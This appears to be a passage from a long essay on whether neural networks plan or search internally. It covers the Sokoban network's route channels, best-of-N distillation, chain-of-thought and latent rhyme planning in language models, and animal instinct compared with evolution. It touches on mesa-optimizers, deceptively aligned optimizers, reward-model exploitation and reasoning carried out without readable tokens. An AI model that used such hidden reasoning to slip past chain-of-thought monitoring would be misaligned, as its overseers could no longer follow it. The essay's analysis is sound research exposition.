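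A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's parameters. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They identified 59 as path channels, many of which stand for movement in a single direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

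The network first activates squares next to boxes and targets in these channels. Certain parameters then copy the activation in a "right" channel one square to the right, and others copy it backward from a target. These parameters encode the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, so the network learned part of a world model even though nobody trained it to predict anything about the board. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a route and erase it so another route can replace it.

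When two routes for a box compete, the activations for different directions at the same square suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. In a level built with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the connections through which the directions suppress each other were removed, both routes stayed active.

A simplified example shows why the network usually picks the shorter of two routes. Suppose one route from a box to a target is 8 squares long and another is 12, and each grows by one square per tick at each end. The shorter route is complete after four ticks and the longer after six, so the shorter has two ticks to suppress the longer at the box's square. The network can therefore favor the shorter route without representing either length as a number. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of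 two paths.

### Does the network search for something?

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search and to have an explicit objective. The Sokoban network meets the search requirement better than the objective requirement.

The network's activations spread over an internal copy of the board, where they represent several routes at once and eliminate all but one, without moving any boxes. The network compares directions at individual squares, and the researchers describe no step at which it scores complete solutions for all four boxes.

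In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several plans, possibly incomplete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a number representing each plan's value and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed for the same levels. They later found the competition between routes, which weakens that conclusion.

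In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. They argue that the activations in the path channels work like a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, and both spread along the routes. But they report that these activations don't reflect a route's length, even though training penalized every step. The preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow. They regard this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward.

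There may also be reason to doubt that the Sokoban network has an explicit objective. An engineer could redirect PlaNet's search by replacing its reward predictor. The Sokoban network takes the positions of the targets as input, so moving a target changes the plan, but the aim of bringing boxes to targets seems to be built into the same parameters that grow the routes. An engineer who wanted the network to keep boxes away from targets would have no separate component to replace. The network meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning on the present evidence, but it is a mesa-optimizer only if an objective spread through the procedure counts as explicitly represented.

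### How wide the word "search" is

The difficulty goes beyond Sokoban. In *Searching for Search* (2022), Dupuis and Janus look for what Monte Carlo tree search, A* and other algorithms that everyone would call search have in common. At the most general level, each reduces a large set of candidates to one that meets some criterion. But an image classifier also narrows a huge range of possible inputs to one label, and few people worry that it is a mesa-optimizer.

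People often search without listing candidate solutions. A chess player may look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them, and so rule out many moves without considering each one. A network might do something similar. Researchers who looked only for candidate moves would then find nothing and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't search. Dupuis and Janus warn that such experiments often test a narrower hypothesis than intended.

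Positive results can also mislead, because a probe that seems to detect whether a chess king is safe may be detecting something correlated with safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. The probes in the Sokoban studies had a form of this problem, since they gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for the agent's own movements directly, they changed its next action in 53 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent when they used a probe.

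Hudson, in *Searching for Searching for Search*, doubts that looking for search inside networks is worthwhile. He wrote a definition broad enough to cover every process that could reasonably be called search, but judged it useless because it gives no guidance about what to look for in a network. A narrower definition might miss whatever the network does. Even finding search might disappoint researchers, because many search processes may have no consistent objective.

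Hudson suggests looking for the steps that make up a search, such as generating, eliminating, scoring, comparing and selecting options. This describes the Sokoban results well. The network generates routes, eliminates blocked ones, and compares and selects through suppression, though researchers disagree about whether it scores them. Hudson's worry about objectives also applies, since researchers found the plan and much of the procedure before they had a clear account of the network's objective. Finding the procedure was still useful. By making the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one.

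### How much depends on the network

The DRC suits Sokoban because its memory is laid out as a grid, like the game. The targets are visible from the start, so the network can build routes backward from them. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

They did find preliminary evidence of planning in a more ordinary network, which has no memory and runs its 24 blocks of layers once per move. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. The network may plan the box pushes before the agent's movements.

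Later work measured the effect of repetition. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents that carry their memory from one move to the next with agents that don't, at about the same amount of computation. The best agent with memory, which had four layers, outperformed the best agent without memory, which had eight. An agent with only two layers began with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up over the following moves. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a network that applies the same layers repeatedly within each move. It solved more Sokoban levels than the DRC with fewer parameters. It far outperformed a network that used the same amount of computation without repetition in tasks where most decisions require planning several steps ahead, while in others the two performed about equally.

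Deciding whether an agent plans may therefore require looking at more than one pass through the network, because a shallow agent may do only part of its planning before its first move and the rest while moving.

### Planning in training and planning in use

The DRC was trained without a planner but plans when it acts, so planning in training is not necessary for planning at run time. It is not sufficient either, because the cart's stored rule came from planning but does not plan. Dreamer's actor is probably another example, since Dreamer is designed to plan in training but not in use.

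Some of the DRC's later training depended on planning by the network itself. Bush and colleagues found that the network's plans emerged largely within the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. From then on, those plans helped choose the moves from which the network learned.

The environment seems to matter more than whether training includes a planner. Hubinger and colleagues' formula favors search at run time in environments like these 900,000 varied training levels. The levels also resemble the random mazes that Vendrov excepted from his doubts about inner search, and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

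The creation-process criterion can't distinguish the DRC from Dreamer's actor, because training either one in a different world would have produced a different policy.

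## Language models trained to copy the best of many answers

The Sokoban network and Dreamer's actor differ in their tasks, architecture and training, so comparing them is a poor way to measure what search at run time adds. Language models allow a closer comparison because engineers can take one model, add a simple search that runs for each question, and then train a copy of the model to give the search's answers without searching.

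### Choosing among sixteen answers

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question in many ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a second network called a reward model scores each one, and a program returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model has typically learned to score from people's choices between pairs of answers.

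Choosing the best of many answers meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because the program searches a set of candidates under an explicit objective. But the objective is outside the language model, which writes each answer without any information about the others or their scores. The optimizer is the program, language model and reward model together. As with PlaNet, engineers wrote the search, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. It is also doubtful as a planner, because it compares finished answers and predicts results only in the sense that the reward model estimates how a person would judge each one.

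Such a simple search can help a great deal. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports success rates on programming tasks that required code to be both correct and faster than a baseline. The rate was 53.3 percent with one attempt, 72.4 percent with two, 89.5 percent with four and 99.9 percent with 16. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of two would have succeeded 78 percent of the time, so the failures probably cluster on the harder tasks. Updating the model's parameters during use, with a similar amount of computation, succeeded only 30.6 percent of the time.

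Running code shows which attempt works, but few questions have such a reliable test. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra candidates improve the answer only if they are diverse enough and the selector is reliable. A reward model estimates people's preferences imperfectly, so a search through enough answers will eventually find some that score well because of its errors.

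### How far the search moves the answers

The effect of best-of-N on a model's answers has a simple formula. An answer's rank, u, is the chance that a single answer from the model scores no higher than it does, so u is 1 for the best possible answer and 0.5 for the median one. The best of N answers has a rank of u or lower only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ. If the model never gives the same answer twice, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N · uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

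The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the answers that best-of-N returns. The logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N for winning answers, so the divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the divergence is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is about 2.65 bits. Narrowing 16 candidates to one takes four halvings, or four bits in Hubinger and colleagues' measure. The divergence is smaller because the best answer is usually near the top of the model's range rather than at the very top.

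Several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit, because a model can give the same answer twice. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-16 will almost always return the good one, but this at most doubles that answer's probability, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which rarely repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the true divergence for N = 16 is within 0.0005 nats of the formula.

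### Training a model to skip the search

Picking the best of 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers like the ones picked this way, but in a single draw. They worked out how likely each possible answer is to be picked as the best of N, and trained the models to match these probabilities.

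To bring the model closer to the target, the method trains it to imitate winning answers, which preserves variety, and rewards its own answers according to their rank, which concentrates it on good ones. In a test on summaries, combining the two matched the target better than either alone.

A large N makes the target expensive to sample and hard to estimate, so the researchers approached it in small steps. Choosing the better of two answers, when each is already the better of two, is the same as choosing the best of four. Four such rounds would equal best-of-16. Training uses a slowly changing reference copy of the model. For each question, the reference copy writes two answers, and the model in training learns to imitate the better one. The model in training also writes its own answer and receives a penalty if that answer scores below both of the others. The reference copy then moves toward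 the improved model. Rewards leveled off when the reference copy stayed fixed but kept rising when it changed. AlphaZero's training has the same loop, with tree search in place of the choice between two answers. Google DeepMind used the method to train versions of its open Gemma models.

If distillation worked perfectly, a model trained to copy best-of-16 would give answers with the same distribution as best-of-16, at a KL divergence of up to 1.84 nats from the original model, so nobody could tell the two systems apart by their answers. But best-of-16 would write 16 answers and discard 15, while the trained model would write only one, and its designers would not have built in any comparison with alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition puts the two systems in different classes, much as Block distinguished a person from a machine that looks up its replies in a list of sensible conversations.

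The searching system and the distilled model would behave differently if the objective changed, as would PlaNet and Dreamer's actor. With a reward model that scores short answers higher, the searching system would give short answers at once, while the distilled model would answer as before. The distilled model would probably give short answers if its prompt, the text given to the model, included a request for them, but only because its earlier training covered such requests.

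In practice, distillation doesn't fully match best-of-N. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tested a similar method on summaries of Reddit posts, with N = 100. Real best-of-100 had the highest average scores at every setting, and the distilled model came closer to it than models trained in other ways. For one post, the original model's summary scored 3.08, a summary from standard reinforcement learning 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and the best-of-100 summary 9.18, so distillation captured about 60 percent of the improvement on that post. The method didn't seem to depend on familiar subject matter, since the model was trained on posts from two forums about relationships and did about as well on posts from other forums.

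### Answering without the written steps

Best-of-N compares finished answers, but a language model can also write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Researchers have also tried to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to answer without such steps. They had it answer questions with the help of intermediate text, deleted that text, and trained the same model to give the answers directly.

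In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". It was right 30.0 percent of the time when answering directly and 44.5 percent when it first rephrased the question. After training, its direct answers were right 98.0 percent of the time. The trained model could do better than the rephrasing method it learned from because the researchers sampled eight answers to each training question and kept only those that matched the majority. A model trained without this filter was right 87.5 percent of the time. In a second task, tracking a coin through a series of flips, training improved direct answers from 56.1 to 75.7 percent, close to the 77.2 percent the model reached by rephrasing.

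The method failed on grade-school mathematics problems. More than two in five of the training answers were wrong, which probably hurt the results, but these problems also depend more on intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without written reasoning. Qwen-7B's results were typical of the three on mathematics and knowledge questions, but the models differed widely on programming.

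| Benchmark | Subject | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 74.4% | 45.7% |

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers, and later passes can use the result. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a way to measure how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without going through something people can read, such as a written token. Distillation can store the results of long computations but doesn't add layers, so the limit on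 steps per token remains.

How well distillation works may depend more on whether the task needs steps done in sequence than on whether the inputs are familiar. In another of the Llama experiments, the model judged which of two responses was better by listing criteria, scoring each separately and averaging the scores. This took five to six times as much computation as judging directly. The distilled judge wrote only four tokens, yet it agreed with people more often than its teacher did, even on a benchmark from a different source than its training data.

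Stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, found that large reasoning models can compress their reasoning and solve hard problems with little text, while weaker models do badly when they have to rely on their own reasoning. They say this explains why distilling a strong reasoning model directly into a weak one often fails. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, that were not allowed to reason in writing. A commenter on the forum version, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons*, pointed out that under this restriction GPT-5.5 makes mistakes when it has to count down and replace the multiples of 7 with other text, even with numbers below 100. The rule is easy, but the model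 has to combine several facts in a single pass.

### Trying alternatives in writing

Reasoning models write at length before they answer. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that two such models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, explore possible approaches in one stage of their reasoning and check the result in another. A model asked for a whole number whose square ends in 44 might write that 10 squared is 100, 11 squared is 121 and 12 squared is 144, and then answer 12.

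This looks like a search at run time, with no outside program running it. The model learned in training to propose answers and reject the ones that fail. A reasoning model is therefore a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer than a model inside a best-of-N program. The objective in the example is also easy to find, because the question states it and the model applies it to each number in the text. When a model redrafts a letter, the text may not show why one draft is acceptable and another is not.

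The written search doesn't always determine the answer. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), researchers cut a model's reasoning off partway and forced it to answer. The answer often stayed the same, especially in larger models. On easy problems, researchers could read the eventual answer from the network's activations well before the reasoning ended. A model could thus write down alternatives after its answer was in effect already fixed. For the mathematics problems in the table, however, leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, so at least on those problems accuracy depends heavily on the written reasoning.

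### Planning a rhyme

A model might also plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning and credit Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) with the first causal evidence for it. Lindsey's group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing both and activating a feature for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, activating a feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

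Hanna and Ameisen argue that predicting a future word from a network's activations isn't enough to show planning, since a probe could do this even for a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They require that something inside the model represent a later word and cause the model to write it, and that the same representation also cause the model to write earlier words that fit the later word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" early on, but it would write "is" next in any case, so this wouldn't meet the second requirement.

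The researchers tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. The smallest two always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening these features where a model had failed made it much better. The effect was much weaker when they froze the network's other features, so it did not come only from a direct link between "accountant" and "an".

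The same models did little long-range planning in couplets. They often represented a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the line to lead up to it. Other studies of open models found more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations could alter both the rhyme and the words leading to it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could read information about the rhyme better at the line break than at the words that followed, and that this difference grew with model size. But the probes show only that the information is present, while Hanna and Ameisen's conditions require it to affect what the model writes.

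Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a feature for a new rhyme worked only at the end of the prompt, right before the model wrote the rhyming word. Activating it at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin then replaced all the network's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

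Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the original finding applies, since the models were at least hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey's group had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because its tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. There are also few results from other domains to compare with the rhymes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found no equally clear features for code or cooking in small models, but notes that these models might still plan in such domains in ways the method can't detect.

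Even the clearest of these results do not show search. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning require a stored goal that shapes the words before it, whereas Bush and colleagues also required an agent to evaluate its plans. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates active at once, "rabbit" and "habit", which could be the start of a search. But a search would also need to compare them under some objective, and the experiments tested only for the planned word and its effects.

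### A large table of small programs

By contrast, some writers on AI safety compare a language model to an enormous lookup table whose entries are small programs, or circuits, rather than answers. On this view, training gives the model a vast number of shallow circuits, and it gets through a long task by using one after another. Supporters point out that on hard problems, models often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failed attempt to work out a better one. They also argue that a general search would be hard to run this way, because a written token can pass on only about ten bits of information.

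Critics reply that a model's steps are connected by more than the tokens it writes. When a model writes a new token, its later layers can also read what earlier layers computed at previous positions, so a decision can influence later words without appearing in the text. For example, the "rabbit" feature was active at the line break and affected a word at the end of the next line. This channel is limited because information can only move to later layers, and a large model has about a hundred. Critics also say that shallow parts can combine into something quite different from any one of them, as logic gates do in a computer. People have limited short-term memory and often follow habits, yet they can reason through long problems. Supporters of the circuit picture concede that long written reasoning complicates it.

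Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give evidence against a cruder version, in which models rely only on statistics about which words follow which. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to do well on new ones. Its internal complexity falls at the same time, which suggests it has replaced stored answers with a general rule. This is evidence against a table of answers, but not against a table of circuits, since a circuit for a general rule can be quite shallow. Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that models' parallel mechanisms differ from human understanding, and such mechanisms fit the circuit picture fairly well.

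### Where a combined system searches

Companies can combine all these methods. For example, a reasoning model trained on best-of-N answers could write several chains of thought for each question and pass the results to a checker that selects one.

The checker's selection meets the run-time search criterion because both the candidates and the objective are explicit. Written reasoning meets it when the model tries alternatives against a stated test and the outcome affects the answer. Millidge had set the condition that an optimization spread over several passes of the network needs a link between them. The written tokens provide that link, so the optimizer is the network together with its text. The evidence does not show that a single pass of a language model meets the criterion, even when the pass represents a word several steps ahead.

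Distillation can move work from one part of a system to another with little change in the answers. Training the model to copy the checker's choices and then removing the checker eliminates one search, and training the model to skip its written steps eliminates another. The amount of search also varies by question. With the same frozen parameters, a model may answer a school science question directly and work through a mathematics problem by trial and error, much as Labiosa and Hanna's agent planned some of its actions and not others.

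## Instincts and the optimization done by evolution

The question of whether a trained policy plans has an older counterpart in animal instinct. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its host's nest before it could have learned that rivals would take its food. Natural selection shaped this behavior over many generations, and the chick acts on the result, much as a frozen policy acts on the results of training. The comparison is complicated because the best-known examples of instinct are less rigid than their reputation suggests, and because evolution, unlike the training of Dreamer or AlphaZero, involves no planning.

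### A goose and her egg

Greylag geese nest on the ground, and an egg sometimes rolls out of the nest. When the goose sees it, she stretches her neck over it, hooks it with the underside of her beak and pulls it back. The egg tends to roll off to one side, so she moves her beak from side to side to keep it on course. If it rolls away, she returns to the nest, notices the egg outside and repeats the movement.

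Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the biological study of animal behavior, analyzed how a goose rolls an egg in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). If someone takes the egg away while the goose is drawing it in, she completes the pull as though the egg were still there, but the side-to-side movements that steer it stop. Lorenz and Tinbergen therefore distinguished the pull, which they called an instinctive pattern, from the steering, a taxis that depends on continuous contact with the egg.

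The pull looks like a stored program that runs to the end once triggered, but other mechanisms could produce it. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, simulates the goose as a control system, which acts to bring something it senses to a target value. When that thing suddenly disappears, the simulated movement also continues. Neither mechanism has to compare the results of pulling with those of other actions, so the goose could be reactive under either explanation.

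### A wasp and her cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous example. She paralyzes a cricket and stores it in a burrow as food for her young. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches in the meantime, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, one wasp did this forty times without taking the cricket inside. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in his writing for some thirty years.

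Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the observations did not fully support it. Fabre did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony took the cricket straight in after a few rounds. Wooldridge also left out an American wasp that broke out of the routine, although his likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's wasp.

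Several biologists later repeated the test, some of them on related wasps that hunt caterpillars.

| Published | Wasps | What they did when the experimenter moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | Repeated the check for as long as Fabre continued in some colonies, but only a few times in another |
| 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Took the prey straight in after four moves on one day, four on another and seven on a third |
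| 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Repeated the check up to 20 times, then took the prey in |
| 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated the check three or four times at most |
| 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 took the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Jane Brockmann's 1985 study was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 places around the nest in random order. Fewer than two in five wasps behaved like the one in the story, and nobody knows how many of those would have continued for forty rounds.

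The repeated check may also be useful. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow, which puts them in position to pull the prey in. Parasites are common around the nests, and Brockmann thought going in again helped keep the prey from getting stuck. A wasp that could weigh these risks might also keep checking, so the repetition is poor evidence that wasps can't weigh them.

The cricket trick is a rough version of the adaptation test. The experimenter changes what happens when the wasp leaves her prey at the entrance, and the wasp can see the result. The wasps that took the prey straight in adapted within one lifetime. But adapting doesn't require planning. The cart's stored rule adapted to swapped wires by recording whether its last push had worked, and a wasp might drop one step of a routine after enough interruptions. Keijzer suggests that the tidy version of the wasp story survives partly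 because people with opposing views can use it. Fabre thought the wasp's rigidity showed that insect minds differ from human ones, while later writers used it to argue that human minds are also mechanisms.

### Evolution as a base optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain how one optimizer can produce another. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is their success in spreading their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected and don't pursue goals themselves. Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, so people can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. In this comparison, evolution is the base optimizer and the brain is a mesa-optimizer, whose goals can differ from evolution's objective. For example,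 deciding not to have children may serve a person's own goals but reduce their genetic fitness.

Hubinger and colleagues don't say whether geese and wasps are mesa-optimizers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular account of their argument, says that evolution optimized animals "very mechanically" for a long time. But an animal's instincts can't settle whether it is a mesa-optimizer, because the term refers to the whole system. A goose that compared several feeding grounds before choosing one would be a mesa-optimizer, even if she rolled her eggs without any search.

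Hubinger and colleagues present the comparison as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One problem is that they require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. Gradient descent computes an error, but nothing in nature computes fitness. Some organisms leave more descendants than others, and biologists call this selection for fitness. On a strict reading, their definition excludes evolution, and Matthew Barnett has argued that it excludes humans too.

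The genome also differs from the parameters of a trained network. It guides the growth of a brain, which then learns for years, so critics argue that evolution is more like choosing a network's architecture and learning rule than like training it. Defenders answer that they need the analogy only to show that selecting for a result need not produce something that pursues it. The human example supports this, but it gives much less support to any prediction about how often training will produce optimizers, since evolution and gradient descent work so differently.

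### Does a reflex count?

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition avoids the question of internal search, but it has difficulty with instincts, a problem Ryan Carey raised in a comment on the forum post announcing the paper. He argued that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and whether anything that precedes the policy counts as representing the system's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

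Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so the reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He gave the same answer for the ant. He was also interested in what might be called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than only inheriting agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

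This reply handles Carey's examples by attributing the agency to the process that produced them. It doesn't supply the procedure Carey wanted for dividing up a physical system. It also makes the system much larger. A reflex together with its evolution includes millions of years of ancestors, while a thermostat and its designer could be in the same room. Most people asked to point to an agent would point to an animal.

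The category of proper agents still applies to the animal itself, and the test is whether the animal can adapt without further evolution. Some animals clearly fail this test for some behaviors. In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs by 180 degrees. The frogs then struck downward at flies above them, and practice didn't correct the error. This is nearly the case of the cart with swapped wires, since the frog's strikes no longer matched where the flies were, and the rule behind them stayed the same. People who wear goggles that turn their view upside down also reach in the wrong direction at first, but after some days of practice they can reach accurately.

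Some reflexes are more complex than others. Western University's *Spinal cord 'smarter' than previously thought* describes experiments in which a person's hand was displaced and the muscles responded too quickly for the brain to have been involved. The response moved the hand back toward its original position in space, instead of just restoring the length of each stretched muscle. The spinal cord therefore adjusts its output to the situation, across several joints at once. This is a sophisticated policy, but nothing in the result suggests that the spinal cord compares possible movements, or that it would adapt if the muscles pulled the other way.

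### Whose reasons explain the act?

Philosophers and psychologists have described the same division of labor between an animal and its history, and they disagree about who has the reasons.

Dennett thinks that there can be reasons that nobody has ever represented, which he calls free-floating rationales in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) and earlier work. For example, a cuckoo chick gets more food if it pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and this is a good reason for the behavior. The chick doesn't know this reason, and evolution has no mind to represent it. A biologist can still discover it, and it explains why cuckoos behave as they do.

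Dennett therefore sees no sharp line between an animal that works out what to do and one that inherits the results of equivalent work done over its ancestors' history. A tree that grows toward the light can count as pursuing light whether the computing happened in the tree or over the course of its evolution. This makes it natural to treat a frozen policy as goal-directed too. His view doesn't depend on the wasp story, since a wasp that stops checking after four rounds may understand the purpose of checking no better than one that continues for forty.

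Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes a triggering cause, which makes a behavior happen now, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger produces that behavior. When a room gets cold and the furnace comes on, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the electrician's work connecting the thermostat to the furnace. The sight of an egg outside the nest is the triggering cause of the goose's movement, and the evolutionary history of geese is the structuring cause.

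Dretske thought that an animal acts for its own reasons only if what its internal states mean has helped to structure its behavior during its own life. Learning can meet this condition. A bird that got sick after eating a certain kind of butterfly avoids that kind because of what the markings came to indicate to the bird. Instinct doesn't meet the condition, because selection acted on the bird's ancestors. If a choir admits only people who can read music, the rule explains why all its members can, but not how any one of them learned to. Similarly, selection explains why there are geese that retrieve eggs, but it doesn't give any one goose her own reason to retrieve them.

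Trained networks don't fit neatly into this account, because training resembles evolution in some ways and learning in others. Dreamer's training repeatedly adjusts a single network, strengthening the connections between what its states indicate and the actions that lead to reward. This is more like the bird than the goose, and it suggests that a frozen Dreamer actor could act for reasons of its own, in Dretske's sense, though it no longer learns. Kenton and colleagues would deny that the frozen actor is an agent, because their criterion depends on whether its behavior can still change and not, like Dretske's, on how the behavior came about.

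John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An animal runs mechanisms that spread its ancestors' genes in the conditions they lived in, without aiming to spread its own, and it will run them even when they no longer help. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon. For most of their history that was the sea, but on a lit beach they may crawl toward the lights of a hotel.

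Tooby and Cosmides thus explain the turtle's crawl by past conditions, not by the turtle trying to survive in its present surroundings or by evolution guiding it now. But executing an adaptation doesn't exclude planning, because the adaptation may itself be a planner. A hungry person who thinks about where to find dinner is executing adaptations, including hunger and the ability to compare options. The phrase rules out fitness as the objective of human planning, as Hubinger and colleagues also do, but leaves open which animals plan.

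### Selection without foresight

The cart from the earlier example shows how selection can find the same rule as a planner. Suppose a workshop builds many carts, each of which pushes by −kx, where k is a number the builders picked at random. Started from x = 1, a cart with a given k moves to 1 − k, so its penalty is

(1 − k)² + k²

The penalty is 0.82 for k = 0.1, 0.68 for k = 0.2 and 0.50 for k = 0.5, the lowest possible value. The builders run every cart, measure its penalty, scrap the worst half and copy the rest with small random changes to k. After enough rounds, nearly all the carts have a k close to 0.5. The builders have found the rule −x/2 without knowing how a push moves a cart and without predicting anything.

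If somebody had swapped the wires in all the carts beforehand, the same procedure would have ended near k = −0.5, so the workshop's carts meet the creation-process criterion. The criterion requires a process that responds to the effects of actions, with or without foresight, which is why Everitt can apply it to evolution as easily as to a designer.

Evolution lacks even the workshop's measurements. Its variants succeed or fail only in real lives, whereas AlphaZero's search can reject a line of play that neither player will ever try. Suppose that one wasp in a thousand has a variant that gives it 1 percent more offspring than the others. Ignoring chance, the ratio of wasps with the variant to those without it grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation, so the variant reaches half of the population after ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 generations.

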